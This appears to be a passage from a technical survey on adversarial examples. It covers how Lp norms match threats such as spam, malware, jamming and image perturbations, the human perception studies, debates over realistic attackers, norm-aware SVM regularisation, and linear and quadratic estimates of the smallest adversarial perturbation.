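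Spam researchers counted edits before anyone attacked deep networks. Demontis and colleagues cite Dalvi and colleagues' *Adversarial Classification* (2004) and Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) for distances that reflect the difficulty of manipulation, such as the number of words a spammer changes. Counting every word equally is a simplification, because a spammer can easily add "meeting" at the bottom of an email, while removing the name of the product defeats the purpose of sending it. Weighted L1 can express this difference by giving each word its own weight.

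L0 and L1 can assign different sizes to the same perturbation when features are counts. To detect malicious PDF files, Demontis and colleagues used 114 features that count how often certain keywords occur. Removing a keyword can break the file, but adding one is easy, so their simulated attacker could only raise the counts, up to the highest values in the training data. Adding ten copies of one keyword has an L1 size of 10 and an L0 size of 1. L0 describes the attacker better if a script inserts the copies at no extra effort, while L1 is better if each copy adds bulk that might attract attention. Demontis and colleagues use L1 for an attacker who wants to modify few features. It equals the number of modified features for their spam filter but only approximates it for the PDF detector.

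Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that attackers can also exploit weaknesses in learned detectors of Android malware. App authors edit code, and a single edit can change many features at once. If adding one library switches on 20 features, the L1 norm counts 20 changes although the author made one. Weighting each feature separately can't fix this, because how much the norm overcounts depends on which features change together.

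### Radio signals and sensors

A radio transmitter has a power limit, and power is the average of the squared signal values. A jammer that sends n samples with average power P therefore has an L2 budget of √(nP). With 1,000 samples and a power of 0.01, the budget is about 3.16. The jammer can use the same energy to send 1,000 samples of size 0.1 or 10 samples of size 1. The L1 sizes of these signals are 100 and 10, so an L1 limit between those values would allow only the second.

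L2 has another advantage for signals. Engineers often describe a signal by its frequencies instead of its values over time. With the usual scaling, the L2 size is the same in both descriptions, while the L1 and L∞ sizes generally change from one to the other.

An amplifier also has a peak output, which adds an L∞ limit. The signal weakens on its way to the receiver, so the perturbation budget is smaller at the classifier than at the antenna. If some frequencies weaken more than others, a weighted L2 norm accounts for the difference.

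If an attacker breaks into some of the temperature sensors in a factory, each hijacked sensor can report any value in its range. The attacker's effort then depends on the number of break-ins, so L0 is the right measure. Under L1, five sensors that are each off by 0.1 count as a smaller attack than one sensor that is off by 1, even though they take five break-ins instead of one. When a device supplies several features, L0 should count devices rather than features, as Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than colour values.

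Plausibility checks weaken the case for L0. If the factory compares neighbouring sensors and ignores wild readings, the attacker can't report arbitrary values, so the threat model should include a cap on each reading as well as the count of altered sensors.

### Image noise

The usual argument for using L∞ on images is that digital devices round brightness to fixed steps, so a change below some threshold in every pixel disappears. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls L∞ a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" given this rounding, because human observers also respond to how many pixels change. The rounding argument also doesn't justify the perturbation sizes in common use, since the customary limit of 8/255 is eight steps of an ordinary 8-bit image, and a change that large easily survives rounding.

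L2 fits better when the concern is random noise rather than an attacker. Under Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel, the probability of a perturbation depends only on its L2 size. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image typically has an L2 size of about 0.55.

Demontis and colleagues compared L1 and L2 attacks that turned a handwritten 9 into an 8. The L2 attack blurred the image slightly, while the L1 attack left obvious specks. They suggest that an attacker who works with images may therefore prefer small changes to many pixels.

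A norm limit has a second purpose, which has little to do with hiding. It is supposed to guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, so that a tester can reuse the old label without asking anyone. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares norms by how well they do this. Among handwritten digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s), the two images from different classes that lie closest in L1 are a 7 and a 9. They can be set beside a noisy copy of a digit in which every one of the 784 pixels changes by 0.2:

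| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 7 to the 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Every pixel by 0.2 | 784 | 156.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

The noisy copy is closer to its original than the 7 is to the 9 only under L∞. Under L0, L1 or L2, a limit large enough to allow this noise would also allow changing the 7 into the 9. Goodfellow adds that uniform noise is an unfavourable example for these norms, and that L0 and L1 can do better in other cases.

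### Do norms measure what people notice?

When a norm stands in for human vision, a change with a small norm can look large, or a change with a large norm can look small. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the first possibility with 399 participants recruited online. Each participant labelled 25 small pictures, choosing from ten answers.

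One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures that an attack had altered to fool a network but not a person, and a third saw pictures with changes of similar size that were meant to fool both. For the L0 test, a team member made the third set by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, compared with 4.90% for the software attack. The figures below give the share of correct answers.

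| Limit | Pictures | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | Digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most damaging. Changing about 35 well-chosen pixels makes nearly everyone see a different digit, and a classifier that also changes its answer is arguably right. The other two results are less relevant to current practice, because an L2 size of 6 is 12 times the customary limit for CIFAR-10 and an L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the customary one. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by trial because they had found no accepted limit, and they acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower limits.

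For the second possibility, they point to slightly rotated or shifted pictures from earlier work. One still clearly shows a dog and another a horse, yet each differs from its original in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, by at least 15.83 in L2 and by at least 0.87 in L∞.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked when people first notice a change, which is closer to a stealthy attacker's concern. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see it. The study used ten perturbation patterns for each photograph. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

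Just-noticeable changes to the same photograph differed in size, whereas a norm that matched human vision would give them all the same size. On the panda photograph, the fast gradient sign pattern became visible at a median L1 size of about 1.07 million (with pixel values from 0 to 255), while a pattern of 96 scattered pixels became visible at 8,928.

Another comparison rules out every p-norm as a measure of how visible a change is. Two patterns each changed 288 red values by equal amounts. Because p-norms ignore where pixels are, the two patterns have the same size under every p-norm at equal strength. But on the cat, the median participant noticed the change at a strength of 37 when the values lay around the eyes, and only at 62 when they were scattered.

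The 3-norm (the cube root of the sum of cubed absolute changes) came closest to human judgement, and the panda figures illustrate a possible reason. The gradient sign pattern became visible at about 4 levels in each of 268,203 values, and the scattered pixels at 31 levels in 288 values. The first pattern is 120 times as large as the second under L1, about 4 times as large under L2, and about one-eighth as large under L∞. The two differ by only about 25% under the 3-norm. The 3-norm still left a lot of variation unexplained. Structural similarity, a common measure of image quality, and distances between a neural network's internal features both did worse.

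Sen and colleagues used only three photographs, and their participants could go back to the original at any time. A real inspector often can't, and so would probably miss more. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. Twenty people each picked the five images closest to a source image, and on average their picks differed from the L1 ranking in more than one place.

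Norms are still useful for images despite these studies, because a small enough change under any of these norms is invisible, except under L0, where even a single changed pixel can stand out. But norms are not a reliable way to rank changes that people might see. An attack with an L2 size of 1.2 is not necessarily harder to notice than one with an L2 size of 1.5.

### Attacks that no norm describes

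An L∞ limit suits rotations poorly. The attacker chooses only the angle, but rotating an image by a few degrees changes almost every pixel. An L∞ limit large enough to include the rotated image would also include nearly every other image. The natural measure is the angle, so the attack searches over angles instead of δ.

A sticker on a real object is closer to an L0 attack, since it covers some pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. But an L0 constraint would also let the attacker scatter the same number of pixels anywhere in the image, which a sticker can't do. A sticker also has to work from different distances and in different light. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) mentions fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are hard to specify mathematically, and suggests that no single simple type of perturbation is likely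 to cover what a deployed model will encounter.

Choosing a norm is even harder for malware, because its author can rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working. Some viruses already encrypt most of their code and vary the part that decrypts it. The rewritten file can differ from the old one in nearly every byte and still serve its author just as well. A distance between feature lists doesn't measure whether the program still does its job, which is the real constraint on the attacker.

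### Are small-norm attackers realistic?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that many attackers need small changes. They sort attackers by what they may submit. Some must make a change that nobody can detect. Others only have to preserve the content, avoid looking suspicious or deliver some payload, and some can submit anything. Most of the defence papers they discuss assume something close to the first kind of attacker. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example.

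The real attackers in their examples behave quite differently. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the fight don't mind. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works reliably and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

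Often the attacker needs no perturbation. The robustly trained CIFAR-10 network that Sharif and colleagues attacked classifies 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, so an attacker who can try one image after another should find an error after about eight attempts. Gilmer and colleagues note that many defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

They also tried a crude attack on a digit classifier that had withstood every published L∞ attack up to a size of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, which left the digit perfectly readable but reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts.

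The main reply is that small norms were never meant to describe the attacker. Goodfellow, a co-author of both the critique and the 2014 paper on linear explanations of adversarial examples, regards research on them as basic research. In this view, the norm problem is a controlled test with a clear definition and automatic correct labels, and solving it might yield lessons for harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues accept that this was the original intention but observe that it hadn't worked out by 2018. The best defences trained directly against the chosen norm, and the benefit did not seem to extend to other threats.

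Goodfellow also objects to counting only ordinary errors. An attacker can find an adversarial error on purpose and repeat it at will, so even a rare kind of mistake can matter a lot. He would weight ordinary and adversarial errors by how often the system will face an attacker. Suppose a defence loses 5 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 45 points under attack. It raises overall accuracy if attacks make up more than 5/(5 + 45), or 10%, of the inputs. For one real defence against L∞ attacks, the threshold was 7.1%.

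The criticism applies to papers that justify a small image norm by citing street signs or face recognition. It hardly applies to the jammer, whose power is physically limited, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt earlier spam research that gave a realistic justification for an L0 limit. The minimal perturbation is also still valid as a measurement of the classifier. An L2 minimum of 0.3 measures how close an input lies to the decision boundary, whether or not a real attacker would perturb the input in that direction.

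### The defender's choice of weights

A defender who knows the attacker's norm can choose weights that force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest successful perturbation is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, so at a given margin the defender wants a small dual norm. The table below shows this size at a margin of 2 for three weight vectors, each with an L2 norm of 5.

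| Weights | L1 minimum | L2 minimum | L∞ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (4, 2, 2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.222 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Even weights are best against the L1 attacker, because no single feature is especially influential. They are worst against the L∞ attacker, who can change every feature at once but gains nothing from a feature with zero weight. The L2 attacker does equally well against all three sets of weights.

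Training can take this into account. A support vector machine, or SVM, is a linear classifier that computes f(x) = w·x + b and outputs its sign, +1 or −1. Each training example has a correct label y of +1 or −1 and a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The loss is zero only if f(x) has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Demontis and colleagues use a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) about an adversary who moves the training examples while the SVM is learning, where the sizes of the moves can add up to at most c.

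Moving an example by u changes f by at most ‖u‖ times the dual norm of w, and the hinge loss can't rise by more than that. All the moves together therefore add at most c times the dual norm. The adversary can achieve exactly this increase by spending the whole budget on one example whose loss is already positive. If no plane separates the two classes, there is always such an example. Training against the adversary then amounts to minimising

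> c × (dual norm of w) + the sum of the hinge losses on the original examples

The first term is a regulariser, a penalty on the weights. Against an L2 attacker, it is the L2 norm of the weights, which the standard SVM already penalises. Against an L1 attacker, it is the largest absolute weight, which pushes the weights towards equal size. Against an L∞ attacker, it is the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.

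Demontis and colleagues tested this on the spam and PDF data. They drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples from each dataset, trained on half of them, and let an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier modify the malicious samples in the other half. They repeated this five times. As the number of modified features grew, the SVM that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly, as the theory predicts for sparse attacks. On the digit example, that SVM was among the more secure under the L1 attack, but the standard SVM was more secure under the L2 attack.

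Even weights have a practical cost. A classifier with many zero weights runs faster and needs less memory, which matters on phones and other small devices. Demontis and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that penalises

> (1 − ρ) × (sum of absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

A ρ near 1 favours security against L1 attacks, and a ρ near 0 favours setting more weights to zero. On the spam and PDF data, a compromise between the two held up reasonably well under attack, with far fewer non-zero weights than the most secure SVM. For L2 attacks, the suggested penalty mixes the sum of absolute weights with the squared L2 norm.

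They also measured how even the weights were, dividing the sum of absolute weights by the number of features times the largest absolute weight. This gives 1 for equal weights and 0.5625 for (4, 2, 2, 1). The measure was misleading on the PDF data, where the compromise had less even weights than the standard SVM but was more secure. The attacker could only add keywords, so large weights on keywords that count towards "malicious" didn't help them. The measure doesn't reflect this because it ignores the signs of the weights, as any norm does.

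Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, likewise find that the right regulariser depends on the attack. They also improve security by penalising the two kinds of classification error unequally. For non-linear SVMs, security also depends crucially on the kernel, the function that measures similarity between inputs. Some kernels produce a boundary that encloses the legitimate data more tightly, so a malicious sample has to resemble legitimate ones more closely to evade detection.

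The equivalence between training against an attacker and adding a penalty is exact only for linear classifiers, and the penalty protects only against attacks bounded in the norm the defender chose. Neural networks have no such simple penalty, and robustness to one norm often does not carry over to another.

### Threats and their norms

| Threat | Norm | Reason | Known mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
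| Adding or removing words that a spam filter checks | L0 or L1 (equal for yes-or-no features) | Each edit costs about the same | Some words are essential to the message |
| Adding keywords to a malicious PDF | L1, increases only | The cost grows with every insertion | Extra copies may be free, which favours L0 |
| Edits with different prices | Weighted L1 | Each feature has its own price per unit | One edit can change many features together |
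| Jamming a radio signal | L2 | The transmitter has a power limit | Amplifiers also have a peak limit, and the signal weakens on the way |
| Taking over a few sensors | L0, counting devices | The attacker pays per break-in | Plausibility checks catch extreme readings |
| Faint changes to an image | L∞ | Each pixel has its own small limit | People also notice how many pixels change, and where |
| A limited total change without glaring pixels | L1 with a cap on each coordinate | Both the total and the peak matter | The right cap varies between models |
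| Rotating or shifting an image | None | A tiny movement changes almost every pixel | Every pixel norm rates it as huge |
| Putting a sticker on an object | None (L0 is closest) | The attacker controls one patch completely | L0 also permits scattered pixels |
| Rewriting malware | None | The program only has to keep working | A harmless-looking rewrite can change nearly every byte |

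## Predicting the size from a linear or quadratic model of the loss

Once the norm is fixed, one gradient gives a rough idea of the size of the smallest perturbation before any attack has run. The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises per unit of change in each feature, and backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, finds all of these slopes in one backward pass through the network. The linear loss model assumes that the slopes stay the same away from x:

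> loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

This is accurate for a small enough δ. Whether adversarial perturbations are that small varies from network to network.

### One gradient, three attacks

A perturbation within a budget of ε can raise a linear loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient g, as for a linear classifier. The step that achieves this increase depends on the norm. Suppose the gradient is (4, −2, 2, 1) and the budget is 0.1.

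| Limit | Best step | In the example | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε times the sign of each slope | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| L2 | ε times g divided by its L2 norm | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.5 |
| L1 | the whole budget on the steepest feature | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

The L∞ step is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 version "Fast Gradient L2". The box constraint makes the L1 step of little use on images at the usual budget of 12.

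Goodfellow and colleagues used their method to argue that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Others had blamed extreme nonlinearity or overfitting. Designers choose units such as the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and they tune more curved units to stay in their most linear range. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, a step computed only from the slopes at x should still raise the loss some distance away.

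With an L∞ budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1. Those images had been rescaled, so this budget isn't comparable with limits on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

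These error rates show that the signs of the slopes at x remain useful to an attacker farther from x. They are weaker evidence that the slopes keep their values, and predicting a perturbation's size is a stricter test of that, because a step can succeed even if the loss rises much faster or slower than predicted.

### The first-order estimate

For this purpose the margin is a better quantity to model than the loss, because the decision changes exactly when the margin reaches zero. Setting its linear model to zero gives

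> estimated smallest size = margin / (dual norm of the margin's gradient)

If a network has a margin of 2 at some input and the margin's gradient there is (4, 2, 2, 1), the estimates equal the exact sizes for the four-feature linear classifier.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive the estimate for every p-norm and describe it as the least size that an adversarial perturbation should have. That is only true of the linear model. If the real margin falls faster further out, a smaller perturbation works. (Anyone who implements their formula for the perturbation itself should also know that, as printed, it lacks a division by the gradient's dual norm.)

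They also compared the average estimate with the average L∞ size that DeepFool found on four networks. The DeepFool sizes are relative to the largest value in each image, which is close to 1 for digits.

| Network | First-order estimate | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

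The networks are in the same order in both columns. The estimates are close to DeepFool's values for the digit networks, but only a third of them for the CIFAR-10 networks. Some of this gap may arise because DeepFool's perturbations aren't necessarily minimal, so their sizes are only upper bounds on the smallest size. Still, the estimate seems more reliable for ranking networks than for predicting the size itself.

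With several wrong classes, the estimate is the smallest of their ratios. An attacker can use the same reasoning to choose which class to target. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) chooses targets by assuming that the network is almost linear at the distances where adversarial examples lie. On several robust models, this method beat AutoAttack and ran more than five times faster. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks that targets the classes with the highest scores.

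### Regression and the squared change in output

A regression model outputs numbers instead of a class. Examples include a network that adds colour to grey photographs and an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Since there is no class to change, the attacker tries to move the output as far as possible while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. The usual loss is the squared distance between the output f(x) and the correct answer y.

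A linear model of this loss fails because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, and a good model's error is close to zero. Often the attacker doesn't know y (the true colours of the photograph, say) and has to treat the current output as correct. The input is then at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is exactly zero however large the curvature is.

Balda and colleagues therefore linearise the output and keep the square. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes with one row per output and one column per input. The output changes by about Jδ, and the problem becomes

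> maximise ‖Jδ‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Take a model with three inputs and two outputs, where the columns of J are (8, 0), (1, 6) and (3, −5), and let ε be 1.

Under an L1 constraint, the best perturbation changes only the input whose column has the largest L2 norm. Splitting the change across several inputs would mix their columns, and the mixture can't be longer than the longest of them. Here the first input changes by 1 and the squared change in output is 64.

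Under L2, the answer is the top right singular vector of J, the input direction that J stretches most. In the example, this is about (0.80, −0.21, 0.56), with a squared change of 78.6. The opposite direction works equally well.

Under L∞, at least one of the best perturbations changes every input by the full amount, so the attacker only has to choose the signs. The best choice here is (1, −1, 1), which moves the output by (10, −11), a squared change of 221. Reversing every sign makes no difference, so with three inputs there are only four patterns to try, but each further input doubles the number. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The right sign for each input depends on the signs of all the others, whereas in the linear model each sign could be chosen separately.

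Balda and colleagues use a quick approximation that adds the columns from longest to shortest, choosing each sign so that the new column points roughly the same way as the sum so far. In the example, it fixes the second column's sign as plus too early and ends with a squared change of 157 instead of 221.

Predicting the size of the smallest perturbation requires a threshold for how large a change in output counts as a failure. If the threshold is an L2 change of τ, the predicted sizes are τ/8 in L1, τ/8.87 in L2 and τ/14.9 in L∞.

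In their experiments, averaged over 20 images per dataset, a single step from the quadratic model was competitive on the digit autoencoder with attacks that recomputed a linear model many times. That autoencoder removed random noise but not the noise from the quadratic L∞ attack. The quadratic model's drawback is that it needs a lot of memory, since an autoencoder's Jacobian has about 8 × 10¹¹ entries for colour images of 680 by 480 pixels. For images this large, they go back to the linear loss model but compute it at a random point near x, where the gradient is no longer zero.

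### Adding curvature

A classifier's loss usually does have a slope at x, and curvature then corrects the linear estimate. The quadratic loss model is

> loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as the features change.

Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 before the decision changes, the gradient has an L2 norm of 2, and the curvature along the gradient is 4. The linear model predicts a perturbation of size 1/2 = 0.5. In the quadratic model, moving a distance r along the gradient raises the loss by 2r + 2r², which reaches 1 at r ≈ 0.366. This size is smaller because the slope of the loss increases with r.

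In general the direction of greatest curvature differs from the gradient, and the attacker can trade one off against the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, bound the result from both sides. Let c be the required rise in loss, ν the largest eigenvalue of H (the greatest curvature in any direction), and u the unit vector in that direction. Provided ν is positive, the smallest L2 perturbation under the quadratic model lies between

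> (‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) and (|g·u|/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

The lower bound is the perturbation size an attacker would need if a single direction had both the full slope and the full curvature. The upper bound is the size the attacker needs when moving along u. If the gradient points along u, the two bounds are equal, and in the example both are 0.366.

The gap between the two bounds depends on the alignment between g and u, which is 1 when they are parallel. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.43 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for an ordinary network, and 0.90 after training it further on adversarial examples. Two random directions would have an alignment of about 0.02. With the example's other numbers, the size is between 0.366 and 0.524 for an alignment of 0.43, and between 0.366 and 0.388 for an alignment of 0.90.

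The paper also gives a simplified lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, which is worth avoiding when curvature is large. In the example it equals −0.5, which is uninformative because a perturbation's size can't be negative. A tighter expansion of the square root replaces the coefficient 2 with ½ and gives 0.25.

Negative curvature makes the linear estimate too small. If the curvature along the gradient is −1, the loss rises by 2r − ½r², which reaches 1 at r = 0.586 rather than at the linear estimate of 0.5. If the curvature is −2, the rise peaks at 1, when r = 1. If it is −4, the rise peaks at 0.5, so no step along the gradient succeeds. A step in another direction may still succeed if the loss curves upwards there. If the loss curves downwards in every direction, the quadratic model may have no solution, although the real network can still have an adversarial example further away, where the model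 no longer applies.

All of these bounds apply only to the quadratic model, so they guarantee nothing about the network. Replacing ν with a limit on the curvature of the margin everywhere turns them into a guarantee. For example, if the margin is 1, its gradient has norm 2 and its curvature never exceeds 4, no L2 perturbation smaller than 0.366 changes the decision. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds such limits from the individual layers and trains networks to have large certified sizes.

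Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether curvature causes fragility or only accompanies it. They trained a network on ordinary images with a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short step. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ limit of 8/255, was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% for normal training and 43.7% for training on adversarial examples. So reducing curvature accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though apparently not all of it.

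They present this as the opposite of the view that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The two views concern different quantities, slope and curvature. At a given slope, upward curvature makes the smallest perturbation smaller, as in the drop from 0.5 to 0.366, but a perfectly linear network with a steep slope is still fragile.

### An attack that uses second derivatives

Sequential quadratic programming is a standard method for optimisation with nonlinear constraints. It solves a series of quadratic programs, each built around the latest point. *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in an attack called SQUAT to find the smallest L2 perturbation that makes the classifier predict a chosen class.

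Each round replaces the requirement that the target class outscore the others with a linear approximation. The objective includes the curvature that this approximation leaves out, weighted by how strongly each constraint restricts the solution. Solving this problem gives the next step.

The method works well only from a good starting point, so SQUAT begins at a random image of the target class and first takes 2,000 steps that ignore the curvature of the scores and need less computation. It then takes about 20 second-order steps, which account for most of the computation because computing a full Hessian for a 784-pixel digit is about as much work as 784 forward and backward passes.

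Beuzeville and colleagues compared the median L2 size on 500 handwritten digits for one small network trained in three ways.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Robust training, L2 | Robust training, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 |
| ALMA (2021) | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.28 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Croce and Hein | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.63 |
| Rony and colleagues (2018) | 1.31 | 2.55 | 1.80 |

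SQUAT found the smallest perturbations on the ordinary network, by a narrow margin, and came second to ALMA on both robust networks. It used roughly 18,000 forward and 36,000 backward passes per image on the L∞-trained network, compared with 4,000 of each for ALMA. Its step length also had to be tuned for each network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second-order steps, so it is weak evidence that using curvature justifies the extra computation.

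### Where first-order estimates mislead

The most basic problem for a linear prediction is distance from the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found linear predictions very accurate for an L∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 4/255, about three times as much. The fast gradient sign method, which uses a single gradient, left their ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 38.0%. An attack that recomputed the gradient over 20 small steps left it with 0.2%, so the single gradient was badly misleading. Further training on adversarial examples made the network flatter, and a single gradient was then nearly enough, with accuracies of 61.0% and 56.9% under the two attacks.

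A saturated loss causes errors in the predicted size even when the margin is linear. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), and the decision changes when the loss reaches log 2, about 0.693. Suppose the margin falls by 4 per unit of L2 change.

| Margin | True smallest size | Linear model of the loss | Quadratic model of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.585 |
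| 10 | 2.5 | about 3,800 | about 43 |

When the classifier is confident, the loss is almost flat at x and the estimate becomes very large. The first-order estimate from the margin is exact in both rows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also note that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the cross-entropy but none of the decisions. This scaling doesn't change the ratio of the margin to its gradient, which is another reason to prefer that ratio.

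ReLU networks have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. Suppose a margin of 2 falls at a rate of 1 for the first 0.1 units of distance and at a rate of 10 after that. The linear estimate is 2 and the true size is 0.29. Second derivatives don't help, because the raw scores of a ReLU network have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the gradients at two points a short distance apart. That distance has to be large enough to cross the kinks that matter.

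Masked gradients are the most dangerous case, since they make a fragile classifier look robust. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying the image, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the estimated size is infinite, even though the decision boundary has hardly moved. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite work from 2018 that broke defences of this kind by substituting an approximate gradient.

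The predicted size can be checked by running the network once at the predicted point. If the decision changes there, the predicted size is a valid upper bound. If the margin is still far from zero, the slope has changed along the way and the estimate is unreliable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, so estimates averaged over training images overstate robustness on new ones.

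### Does the size shrink as inputs grow?

How a linear classifier's vulnerability changes with the number of features d depends on how its weights scale with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that vulnerability grows like √d in deep networks at the start of training, assuming that the weights are independent across layers and uncorrelated within each unit, with mean zero and the usual variance, and that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights. They also assume that every input connects to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes, a condition that convolutional networks nearly satisfy. The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose connections skip layers.

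Under these assumptions, the L2 norm of the scores' gradient doesn't depend on d, so at a fixed margin the first-order L2 estimate stays constant as d grows, as it did for a linear classifier with weights of typical size 1/√d. They observed the growth in vulnerability after training on CIFAR-10 images that they had enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels.

A first-order estimate doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gives a proof for fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers, and each layer much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x with d features, most such networks change their answer within an L2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and following the gradient finds such a change. If a typical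 feature has size 1, then ‖x‖ is about √d, so the distance stays roughly constant as d grows and shrinks only relative to ‖x‖. This agrees with the first-order estimate.

They also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of 1,000 images, scaled to an L2 norm of 28, they found adversarial examples a few units away. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they had been trained and their hidden layers all had the same width.

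Changing the classification by altering only a few features is much harder in this setting. Daniely and Schacham give the example of a linear classifier whose weights are at most 1/√d and whose score is at least 1. With d = 784 features, an attack that alters only one feature would have to change it by at least 28, while valid values lie between −1 and 1.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) allows a wide range of layer widths and attributes the effect to such networks being very close to linear locally, despite their kinks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) credits a 2023 paper with removing the width condition and proves a similar result for random convolutional networks. The convolutional result requires a fixed depth, smooth activation functions (which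 excludes the ReLU) and limits on the layer widths.

Their proof bounds the error of the first-order estimate. With high probability, the output is at most a, the gradient's norm is at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3, and moving 2a/C along the path of steepest descent lowers the output by at least 4a/3, enough to flip its sign. A further argument shows that one gradient step is enough. The distance can't be much smaller in general, because even a random linear classifier typically needs a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that in high dimensions a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to the input, so the input lies close to the boundary relative to its length.

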